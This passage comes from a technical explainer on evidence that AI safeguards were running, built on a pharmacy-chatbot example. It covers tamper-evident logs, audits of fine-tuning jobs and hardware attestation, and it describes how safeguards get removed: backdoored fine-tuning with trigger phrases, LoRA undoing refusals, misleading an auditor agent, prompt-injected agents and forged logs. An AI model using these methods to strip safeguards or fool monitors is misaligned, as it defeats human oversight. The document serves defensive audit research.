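
Proving a violation is easier, because it takes only one authenticated email with no matching entry in a complete register of approvals. Similarly, the pharmacy can prove that the filter was off with a single reliable entry, but to prove that it stayed on all month, it needs evidence that no change went unrecorded.

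In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records as it wrote them. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Logs can also have gaps when no one has been dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this and a similar fault left 19 records with missing calls, and nothing in those records revealed the gaps.

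A second log that the harness couldn't write to did work. In it, Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between harness and model, the processes the harness started and the files it changed. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed all 28 falsehoods. On new records, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

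Someone other than the operator can keep the second log. In that test, the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls matched the second log byte for byte. The test used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to other kinds of agent. The method can also miss things that don't pass through the points it monitors, such as the content of a run's last tool output.

If the pharmacy's provider still has the model's answer, an investigator could compare it with the customer's copy. If the dangerous dose is in both, the filter didn't stop it, whatever the pharmacy's log contains. The filter may have been off, or it may have missed the dose.

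*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders that number the events at points an agent has to pass, such as tool calls. An investigator who finds events 41 and 43 but not 42 knows that a record is missing. Actions that avoid those points would not be numbered, so they would leave no gap.

### When a decision counts as recorded

A log can also lose events when nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the filter approves an answer, the chatbot displays it, and the server loses power a moment later. Operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, so the log entry may be lost even though the customer has read the answer.

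In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) argues that no cryptography can remove this gap. A system either waits for the evidence to be written to disk before releasing a decision or accepts that a crash may erase it. Beshane's prototype checks each request against a policy and returns the decision with a signed receipt showing whether the system waited.

In buffered mode, the software returns a receipt marked as not durable once it has handed the entry to the operating system. In the two synchronised modes, it returns nothing to the caller until the operating system confirms that the entry is in storage, which is when the decision counts as recorded. If a write fails, the software stops instead of carrying on with a gap in the log.

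On one computer with four parallel workers, buffered entries took a median of 0.14 milliseconds, and the system handled about 27,000 requests per second. Synchronised entries took 16 milliseconds, and throughput fell to about 242 requests per second. Adding workers didn't help, because every entry went through the same queue.

A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer. At 242 requests per second, one machine could log about 21 million decisions a day, which is enough for a pharmacy chain but probably not for a large AI provider. A provider could use synchronised mode for filter changes, which are rare, and buffered mode for conversations.

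Seyedkazemi Ardebili makes the opposite choice and never lets logging delay the agent. If local storage fills up, the software drops or summarises events under a stated policy. This is reasonable for debugging, but an intruder might be able to flood the log before switching off a safeguard.

Receipts also make it harder to remove an entry later. If the chatbot's customer keeps a receipt, she can demand the matching entry, and if it is missing, the operator would have to explain why. But a request that bypasses the software gets no receipt, and the holder of the signing key could still show different customers different histories.

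Beshane rebuilt an earlier system because its released version didn't reproduce the published performance. The new version is a prototype too, and its tests used a single fixed policy on a single machine. As with *AuditableLLM* and *Agent Flight Recorder*, none of the measurements come from a working AI service.

### Deleting personal data from the log

An unalterable log can conflict with people's right to have their personal data deleted under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the pharmacy put conversations directly into its hash chain and then deleted the injured customer's, the chain would fail its next check, just as if someone had tampered with it.

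The usual remedy is to store the conversation separately and put only its hash in the chain. The pharmacy can then delete the text without breaking the chain. If it mixed a secret key into the hash to stop people from guessing short messages, it should destroy that key along with the text.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may do and encrypts the message contents it stores. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted contents, keeps the row that held them, and adds an entry recording the erasure. An investigator can therefore tell a scheduled deletion from tampering and see when the deletion happened, but can't see what the message contained.

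Operators can also leave the encrypted text in place and destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including backups. But in *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so a deleted event key can be recalculated while the batch key exists. The software calculates batch keys from a master secret, so an operator who kept that secret could presumably recreate those too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether the remaining metadata points to a person.

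*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives two options for deleting whole records. The operator can keep the Merkle roots and proofs for the deleted records, or accept a cut-off date before which nobody can check that the log is intact. The second option is simpler, but a dishonest operator could choose a convenient date.

The administrator's name is also personal data, and it is the part of the entry an investigator most needs. *AuditableLLM* suggests identifying customers by a token that only the provider and authorised auditors can match to a name, and the pharmacy could do the same for its staff. If the pharmacy later deleted the list linking tokens to names, investigators could still use the log to prove that somebody disabled the medical filter at 17:42 on 9 March, but they could not use it to prove who did.

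## Recording and screening fine-tuning jobs

A customer can also remove a safeguard by fine-tuning the model, without changing any filter. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants its chatbot to sound less evasive. It uploads 5,000 transcripts of its pharmacists answering customers' questions, chooses a base model and a few settings, and pays the provider to run the training. It can soon send requests to a new model, whose weights stay on the provider's computers.

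The provider can see the account that ordered the job, every training example, the settings, and the weights before and after training. It can also test the original and fine-tuned models with the same question. It can't see where the customer got the data or what the customer really plans to do with the new model. If the chain had downloaded an open-weight model and trained it in-house, the original developer would see none of this.

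### What the job record should tie together

If the new model later recommends a dangerous dose, the provider has to show which data and settings produced it. An invoice for the training job does little to show this. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a record that links a model to its training data and settings, intended for customers who don't trust the company training their model.

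Before training starts, the software records the exact base model, a hash of its weights, the settings, and the root of a Merkle tree built from the dataset. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, its weights are adjusted slightly, and the software adds a hash for that step to a chain. After the last step, the software adds a hash of the final weights and the time, and seals the record.

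Xia and colleagues left out some of these links in a small test version. Without the link to the settings, someone could swap the base model unnoticed. Without a hash of each batch, the checker accepted data from outside the agreed dataset, and without hashes of the saved training states, it accepted a forged one.

An investigator also needs to know who ordered the job, what purpose they gave, whether they had an approved exemption, and which deployments use the resulting model. With the list of deployments, the investigator can trace a harmful answer back to the training. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) propose recording the source and licence of each training example and a hash of the code that prepared it, which could help trace a bad example to whoever supplied it.

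### An agent that audits each job

Providers can run a content filter over the training data, but a malicious dataset may contain nothing that looks harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could catch jobs that use such datasets before the customer gets to use the model.

Researchers recreated eight published attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Some of the attacks teach a model to comply when it receives a specific standing instruction. Others hide the harmful behaviour in a code, behind a trigger phrase or among many ordinary examples. The rest use data whose bad effects extend well beyond its subject. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the dataset that mixed a few harmful examples into ordinary ones, it flagged some of the ordinary examples and none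 of the harmful ones.

The researchers also trained five models on harmless data: two general collections of instructions and answers, a set of questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and examples of insecure code written for teaching.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training for the task. It could read the training examples, get summaries of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and run code. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to a suspected attack, for example by adding a trigger phrase from the training data. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10.

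Egler and colleagues ran over 1,400 audits. For each combination of tools, they audited every model 20 times, which made 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. When the auditor had all the tools and flagged any score of 9 or more, it caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught every attack at least some of the time.

| What the auditor could use | Malicious jobs caught with no false alarms | Malicious jobs caught at 1% false alarms |
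|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Dataset and questions, with a second auditor reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% |

These results are a good reason to keep the dataset. An auditor who could only question the models caught almost none of the attacks. Many of the attacked models behave normally until someone uses the right code or phrase, which an auditor can find in the training data. A provider that deletes the data after training and keeps only its hash would leave a later investigator in much the same position as the auditor who could only question the models.

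The headline figure depends heavily on the threshold, though. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate false alarms cut detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. The researchers also chose the threshold and the best combination of tools using the same 13 models, so the auditor would probably do somewhat worse on new jobs.

A better model might catch more malicious jobs. With only the dataset and questions, Claude caught 20.3% of them and OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%, both at a 1% false alarm rate, and both models are now old. But attackers can also adapt, for example by planting reassuring messages to the auditor in the training data. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

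### How often a flag would be right

Malicious jobs are presumably rare, which makes a 1% false-positive rate worse than it sounds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and 100 of them are malicious. The auditor flags about 56 of the malicious jobs. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

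56 ÷ (56 + 999) ≈ 5%

A flagged job has about a one in 19 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 1,000 for a job picked at random. The flag is therefore very informative, even though about 18 of every 19 flagged jobs are not malicious. Clearance is less informative because the auditor misses 44 malicious jobs, so about one in every 2,250 cleared jobs is malicious.

The 1% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models, and real customers' jobs are far more varied. At a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor caught 60.1% of malicious jobs. In the same example, that would mean 60 correct flags and 4,995 false ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 1,800, which is too low to establish by testing five harmless models.

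A basic audit, which uses the dataset and questions, cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job in the study. Audits with more tools cost more. Reviewing the flags is more expensive than running the audits. If each of the 1,055 flags in the example took an hour to review, one person would need about six months.

Given these numbers, a provider could reasonably respond to a flag by holding back the new model for a day, preserving the dataset and having a person review the job. It shouldn't close the customer's account or accuse anyone of wrongdoing based on the flag alone.

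The reviewer should start with the audit transcript, which is better evidence than the score. In one audit, the agent worked out a code from three training examples and used it to send a harmful request to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model answered the request. A reviewer can repeat that test but must include the original model, because a strong auditor can sometimes get a harmful answer from a harmless model.

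### Harmless jobs that weaken refusals

Some of the high risk scores for harmless jobs were justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful or coherent. Even the ordinary instruction datasets can interfere with refusals, and the auditor became better at detecting this as it got more tools. A false positive in this study therefore means only that the job wasn't an attack, but the job may still have weakened the safeguard.

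The pharmacy's transcripts could easily have this effect. Its pharmacists answer questions about doses as part of their job, and they may have looked up the customer's age and other medicines first. A model trained on hundreds of these confident answers learns to give them to anyone. A before-and-after test would show that the chatbot now refuses fewer dangerous requests, and the record would show that the chain's data caused this, even though nobody at the chain wanted to remove a safeguard.

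Egler and colleagues knew which jobs were malicious because they had built them. A provider has to infer intent, and the dataset may not be enough to do so, because an attacker can choose examples that look as harmless as the pharmacy's.

The usage log may be more revealing. An attacker who has hidden a model's harmful behaviour behind a code has to type the code to benefit from that behaviour, whereas the pharmacy's customers would never type it. But a coded request doesn't prove that the account holder planned the attack. They may have bought the dataset, or a thief may have used their key to order the job.

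It is easier to establish what the customer knew. Suppose the provider tests the new model and tells the chain that the model now refuses 70% of dangerous medical questions, down from 95%. If the chain deploys the model anyway, a record of the warning and of who acknowledged it would be useful evidence, whatever the chain originally intended.

### Proofs about the training and the change

Auditing agents protect a provider from its customers, while other methods protect customers and regulators from the trainer, who might skip steps to save money or secretly add data. AuditableLLM's hash chain can't rule this out, because a dishonest trainer can write false entries. The alternatives are to prove that the training happened as declared, to repeat parts of it, or to prove something about the finished weights.

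Akgül and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The trainer first publishes hashes of the base model, the settings and the dataset. For each training step, the software proves that the batch came from that dataset and that the weights changed as the settings require. It then combines these into one proof that the declared training on the declared data produced the final weights, within a stated tolerance for rounding and approximation.

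To keep the cost down, they prove only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

W* = W + BA

Here W is a table of original weights and W* is the result. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

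The same proof can enforce limits on the data, such as a maximum number of medical examples. But it counts labels, so a medical example labelled "general" wouldn't count towards the medical limit. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves only that a model was trained on a particular authenticated dataset, not how it was trained.

The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a sample of the training instead. The provider saves intermediate results and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks blocks to check, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area on the provider's side, recalculates those blocks and reports whether they match the saved results. The customer never sees the weights, so the method works for proprietary models.

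The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. If the customer checks a fraction π of the blocks and k of them are bad, the chance of hitting at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps. If the provider replaced 10% of the training examples, checking 20% of all blocks would have only a 35.9% chance of catching it. Checking 10% of the blocks that read the training data would raise that chance to 97.8%.

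Xia and colleagues also replay parts of the training, but their auditor can see the weights and data. Their software prioritizes steps with unusual reported results. This roughly halved the checking time for one kind of cheating but increased it by 38% for another.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, ignore the training and certify only the difference between the old and new weights. Their zero-knowledge certificates can enforce three limits:

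- **Norm** limits the overall size of the change, calculated by squaring the change to every weight, adding the squares and taking the square root.
- **Rank** limits how complex the change can be, so a rank-8 limit allows any change that LoRA could make at rank 8.
- **Sparsity** limits how many weights can change at all.

The checks are fast because they use random tests instead of examining every weight. To check the rank, for example, the software turns the change into a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. A change of higher rank than claimed has a negligible chance of passing. Shang and colleagues also prove that such short certificates require some structure in the change. If the only restriction is that no more than a fixed share of the weights may change, a proof with comparably strong guarantees has to grow in proportion to the size of the model.

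| Method | Statement it supports | Measured cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | The declared training on the declared data produced these weights | 16.8 seconds of proving per step at rank 8 and 31.2 at rank 16; a final proof of about 4 MB, which takes under 0.2 seconds to check | Experimental setup doesn't name the model or its size |
| Jin and colleagues | The sampled blocks followed the agreed data, model and settings | 11–28% more training time and 179–304 GB of storage per 2,048 examples on the largest model | 14 billion parameters |
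| Xia and colleagues | The replayed steps match the sealed record | 13–50% more training time on a 7-billion-parameter model | 14 billion parameters for replay, 7 billion for a full audit |
| Shang and colleagues | The change stays within the norm, rank or sparsity limit | 6.2 minutes to create a 1.7 MB proof, which takes 10.5 milliseconds to check | 124 million parameters (GPT-2) |

The time and storage needed add up over a real job. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, although several machines could share the work. With Jin and colleagues' method, a job with 200,000 examples would need at least 17 terabytes of storage at the measured rate. A provider might accept that for a hospital's model but not for every customer's.

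Shang and colleagues' certificates are the least tested. Their prototype simulates part of the cryptography and was tested on GPT-2, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest models in the replay tests.

Their norm check may also be weaker than they report. It compares a change with 40 random patterns and rejects the change if any result exceeds a cut-off. In their test, it rejected 498 of 500 changes 1.5 times the permitted size. But with the stated settings, their formula puts the cut-off at about 4.4 times the permitted size, so a change of 1.5 times that size should pass all 40 comparisons roughly 87% of the time. Perhaps the prototype uses a stricter cut-off than the formula gives.

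### Whether a certified change can still remove refusals

Shang and colleagues list the removal of safety training among the attacks that motivate their work, but they test only changes that break the declared limit, such as a rank-16 change passed off as rank 8. They don't test whether a change within the limit can remove refusals, and they acknowledge that the certificates constrain the model's weights, not its behaviour.

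A low-rank change can almost certainly remove a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues cheaply undid a Llama model's safety training with LoRA, which makes low-rank changes. A certificate with a rank limit at or above the rank they used would have been valid for their model. A rank limit also doesn't restrict the size of the change, and a sparsity limit restricts how many weights can change but not how far each one can move.

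A norm limit seems more promising because it bounds how much the output can change, but the bound may be too loose to show that the model will still refuse a request. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the output can move by at most L × ε, where ε is the norm limit and L, which can be very large, measures how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. Suppose a model is about to begin its reply with "Sorry" because that word scores two points higher than "Sure". If L × ε is 50, the certificate can't rule out that fine-tuning has reversed the order. A limit tight enough to rule it out might also prevent the customer from teaching the model anything useful.

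Proofs of the whole training run have a different gap, because they can be valid even when the training data is harmful. In Egler and colleagues' study, OpenAI's service presumably trained all eight malicious models exactly as the researchers had ordered, so a proof of honest training would have been valid for all of them. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave properly declared harmful data out of scope.

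Such a proof could still help settle a dispute between the pharmacy chain and its provider. If the chain accused the provider of tampering with the training, a valid proof would rule that out, leaving the transcripts, the settings and the base model to examine. The chain could argue that the provider should have warned it that ordinary transcripts can weaken a model's refusals. Somebody would also need to have kept the transcripts, because a zero-knowledge proof is designed to reveal nothing about them.

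It may be possible to certify behaviour more directly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation they require doesn't depend on the length of the training. If the inputs were harmful requests and the score measured refusals, the proof would show that the model still refused those requests. A model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger phrase would pass unless the auditor included the phrase, and the auditor would probably need the training data to find it.

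## Attesting which model and safeguards were running

To establish what was running when the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a double dose, an investigator needs evidence from the machine that produced the answer. A valid proof about a fine-tuning job doesn't show that the provider is serving the resulting model, and a signature on a downloaded model file shows only who published the file.

Remote attestation can supply that evidence if the machine has a TEE. With a TEE, one company runs the chip and another secures it, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A cloud provider may own the server, but the chip's manufacturer builds in protections that stop the provider from reading or changing the program inside the TEE. The manufacturer also equips the chip to sign statements about that program.

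### From loading the code to checking the signature

Suppose the pharmacy chain runs its chatbot's filter inside a TEE and sends an attestation with every answer. The process has five steps:

1. The pharmacy loads a program containing the filter into the TEE.
2. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program takes the customer's question, gets an answer from the model, applies the filter, and hashes the question and answer together.
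4. The TEE signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the pharmacy can't extract.
5. The customer, or an expert working for her, checks the document.

In symbols:

m = H(f), d = H(x ‖ r), σ = Sign(m, d)

Here f is the program, x the question, r the answer, m the measurement, d the hash of the conversation and σ the signature. The expert checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that m has the expected value, and that d matches the question and answer on the customer's phone. If the program is open source, the expert can build it and calculate the expected m without asking the pharmacy.

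The hash of the conversation is useful only if the measurement matches that of the approved program. A program that skipped the filter could hash the unfiltered answer and still get a valid signature, but its measurement would be different.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD protects the signing key. Its server chips contain a small separate processor that starts before the main one, measures the program and signs the report. The small processor derives its key from fuses set in the factory, and even the most privileged software on the main processor can't read its internal state.

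### A prototype that attests to its filter

People who use somebody else's AI agent usually have to take the developer's word that it has a filter. Letting outsiders inspect the whole agent might expose trade secrets in its prompts. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that proves the filter ran while keeping the agent private (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

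The developer puts a public filter and its settings inside a wrapper program, and the hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it. The wrapper runs a small server that gives the agent its only access to a language model, so the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs all pass through the filter. Users can inspect the wrapper's code but never see the agent.

The prototype used AWS's TEE, Nitro Enclaves, and the open-source agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 as its model. The researchers tried it with two filters: Llama Guard 3, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks an answer's factual claims by searching the web.

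They then simulated tampering by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the answer shown to the user 100 times. The checks caught all 210 changes. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes every time, so the result mainly shows that the researchers had connected the parts correctly. They didn't simulate an attack on the hardware or an agent that breaks out of the wrapper.

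Running inside the TEE made each stage 25–38% slower:

| Stage | Ordinary server | TEE | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 29.7% |
| Answer, in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 27.8% |
| Answer, in the Loki test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 24.8% |

Creating the attestation took about another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because the times varied a lot between runs, but a customer would hardly notice the difference.

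The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run OpenClaw. Most of the difference comes from needing a larger machine, because a Nitro enclave has to hold everything in memory. Over a 30-day month, the bill is about $138 instead of about $7. That could put off a hobbyist, but a pharmacy chain could easily pay it.

The researchers also put the agent on the messaging service Telegram. In their example, a user asks whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a newly launched crypto token and requests an attestation. The agent advises against investing and adds a short summary containing the line "tee_verified: true". That line proves nothing, because any chatbot can type it. The evidence is in the full attestation, which the wrapper attaches when the user sends a special command.

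In this version, the document covers the answer but not the question, so a dishonest operator who controls the chat could present a genuine, filtered answer to one question as the answer to another. For example, "Yes, two tablets are fine" might be good advice about vitamin C but terrible advice about a painkiller. Including the question in the hash, as the main design allows, would expose the swap.

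Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56. F1 combines precision, the share of warnings that were correct (0.59), with recall, the share of unsafe messages that the filter caught (0.54):

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

At that recall, 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would get past the filter, and each could carry a valid attestation. The filter's code has to be public so that users can check it, which also lets a malicious developer test a private copy until a harmful answer gets through. The researchers suggest that users insist on filters that the wider community has tested and recommended, since most people won't evaluate a filter themselves.

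### Tying the served model to an audited one

Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't establish which model generated the answer, because the prototype reached GPT-5.1 through an outside API. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts the model itself inside the TEE.

An auditor sends its test and a provider sends its model to a TEE, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Later, when a TEE serves the model to users, it retrieves that record, hashes the weights the provider has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

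If somebody fine-tuned the pharmacy's model after the audit to remove its refusals, the TEE would not serve it as the audited model. The same check would detect if an employee loaded the wrong version by mistake. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

Their system also handles compression, which changes a model's hash. A provider can compress the model inside a TEE, which then attests that the compressed model was made from the original. The provider can audit the smaller version and serve the full one, but the audit score is then approximate because the two versions may behave differently.

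The researchers tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to fit into a Nitro enclave, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| | Compressed model, in the enclave | Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | Uncompressed model, on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
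| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this appears to be the figure for ordinary processors without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip.

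Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 1.84 tokens per second, an answer of 130 tokens takes over a minute, which is too slow for a pharmacy's customers. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with their own TEE support, such as Nvidia's H100, could cut the overhead to about fivefold. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes attesting to properties of large models on Intel processors combined with the H100.

Attestable Audits would show the pharmacy's investigators that they had the right model and how it scored. It wouldn't show whether a separate medical filter was on unless the pharmacy put the filter in the attested program too.

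### Harmful answers with valid attestations

Asad and colleagues write that a measurement establishes "identity, not behavior". A TEE will measure a program that contains a back door and sign the result as it would for any other program. Somebody therefore has to examine the code, publish the measurements of trustworthy versions, and update that list after every software release. A mismatch may mean that somebody removed the filter, or that the pharmacy installed an update before its measurement was added to the list.

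The measurement also covers only what the TEE loaded at the start. If the pharmacy's filter reads an on/off setting from a control panel while it runs, an administrator could switch it off at 17:42 without changing the measurement. Proof-of-Guardrail avoids this by putting the settings inside the measured wrapper, so changing a setting means loading a program with a different measurement. A pharmacy with the same protection could no longer change its filter with one click.

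Other parts of an AI system may run on machines the TEE doesn't measure. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, the wrapper sent messages to Llama Guard 3 through an outside API. The attestation could show that the wrapper called the API, but not that the API used the real Llama Guard. The wrapper can use encryption and a fixed certificate to confirm that it reached the right company, but users still have to trust that company to run the right model.

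The agent is also unmeasured, because the design is meant to keep it private. The developer might secretly instruct it to recommend the pharmacy's most expensive products. If the developer can load executable code and not just prompts, a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter.

*AEX* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme that signs the requests and responses of AI services, so that customers can detect an intermediary that changes them. The signatures don't establish which weights ran and, as with more complex schemes, they don't rule out hidden prompts.

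An attacker can also take over an agent without touching its code. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an agent that follows malicious instructions it reads in a document. The TEE still runs exactly the code it loaded, so every check passes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a scheme that signs each tool call. A call the agent makes under an attacker's influence gets a valid signature, although the scheme can still reject calls outside the agent's permissions.

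For the pharmacy, the cases come out as follows, assuming that the attestation covers the filter's code, the question and the answer:

| What happened | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Somebody removed the filter from the program before loading it | Wrong measurement |
| Somebody changed the answer after the filter approved it | Wrong hash for the conversation |
| Somebody switched the filter off through a setting outside the measured program | Nothing wrong |
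| The filter ran but missed the dangerous dose | Nothing wrong |
| An outside company ran a weaker version of the filter's model | Nothing wrong |
| Hidden or injected instructions led the model to recommend the dose | Nothing wrong |

A valid attestation is still useful in the last four cases because it rules out the first two. An investigator who knows that the filter's code ran on this exact answer can stop questioning the staff who install the software and start testing the filter.

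### Physical access to the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can read protected data in current TEEs and, on some of them, forge attestations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the problem extends to Nvidia's attestation for graphics chips, which relies on the affected processors.

The manufacturers had never promised to prevent physical attacks like this. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide a fix because physical attacks are out of scope for its TEE. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the latest attack outside the laboratory.

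That position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring in an investigation, where the suspect may have access to the machine. If the pharmacy keeps its server in a back office, its own staff could in principle tamper with the evidence about their filter. If it rents the server, its staff can't easily get near the machine, so it is harder to claim that they faked the attestation. But in a dispute between the pharmacy and the cloud provider, the provider would have access to the machine and could in principle tamper with the evidence.

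AWS's Nitro Enclaves require particular trust in AWS, because it both runs the servers and vouches for the measurements. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' TEEs, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But if any one of those TEEs is compromised, it can leak the confidential model.

Sakurai, who works at a confidential-computing company, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), he proposes proving which organisation manages the machine instead. The organisation issues a certificate for each chip's unique identifier, and whoever checks an attestation also checks that its identifier matches the certificate, so somebody with a compromised machine at home can't pass it off as one in the organisation's data centre. In tests on Intel's TEEs, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

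AMD and Intel have similar schemes. AMD's is mainly for cloud providers, while Intel's should be open to any owner but works only on Intel's chips. None of these schemes helps if the organisation attacks its own machines, which Sakurai leaves out of scope. With these schemes, unlike ordinary attestation, an investigator can learn the name of the organisation responsible for the machine, but that organisation may still not know who changed the filter.

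An attestation can also weaken as evidence over time. Asad and colleagues mention that researchers extracted a root secret from the first generation of AMD chips with the current type of TEE, which made forged reports possible. An investigator with an old attestation should check whether anyone has since broken that chip or its firmware. The pharmacy could guard against later forgery by sending a hash of each attestation to an outsider the same day. If the hash shows that an attestation existed before the break, the attestation is much harder to dismiss, although somebody may have known about the flaw before it became public.

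### When a missing attestation is evidence

If the injured customer's answer has no attestation, the chain may have removed the filter, but it may also never have used a TEE, or the attestation server may have been down. In the Telegram demonstration, a user gets the full attestation document only by asking for it, so most filtered answers would leave the user without one.

The more often honest operators fail to produce an attestation, the weaker a missing one is as evidence that safeguards were off. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 100,000 chatbot answers came from systems with the filter off, and nobody can produce a valid attestation for those 1,000.

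If attestation is voluntary and only 5% of the filtered answers have one, 94,050 filtered answers have none. The chance that an answer without an attestation came from an unfiltered system is:

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 94,050) ≈ 1%

This is almost exactly the chance for an answer picked at random, so the missing attestation is close to worthless as evidence. Now suppose attestation is compulsory and fails for only one filtered answer in 1,000:

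1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91%

A missing attestation is now good evidence that the filter was off, provided that filtered answers reliably receive one. If attestation failed for 1% of filtered answers, the probability that an answer without an attestation was unfiltered would fall to about 50%, and an investigator would need to rule out a technical fault before accusing anybody.

A valid attestation shows that the measured program handled a particular answer, whether the law required the attestation, a customer asked for it or the developer wanted to advertise. It covers only that answer, though. An operator could run an attested chatbot for inspectors and an unfiltered one for everyone else, and every attestation the inspectors saw would be valid. The inspectors would have to collect attestations from ordinary customers' conversations to discover the difference.

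Attestation becomes compulsory in practice when software stops without it. The pharmacy's app could block any answer that arrived without a valid attestation document. The injured customer would then have seen an error message instead of a dose, at least if the filter was missing rather than evaded. However, an outage in the attestation service would take down the whole chatbot.

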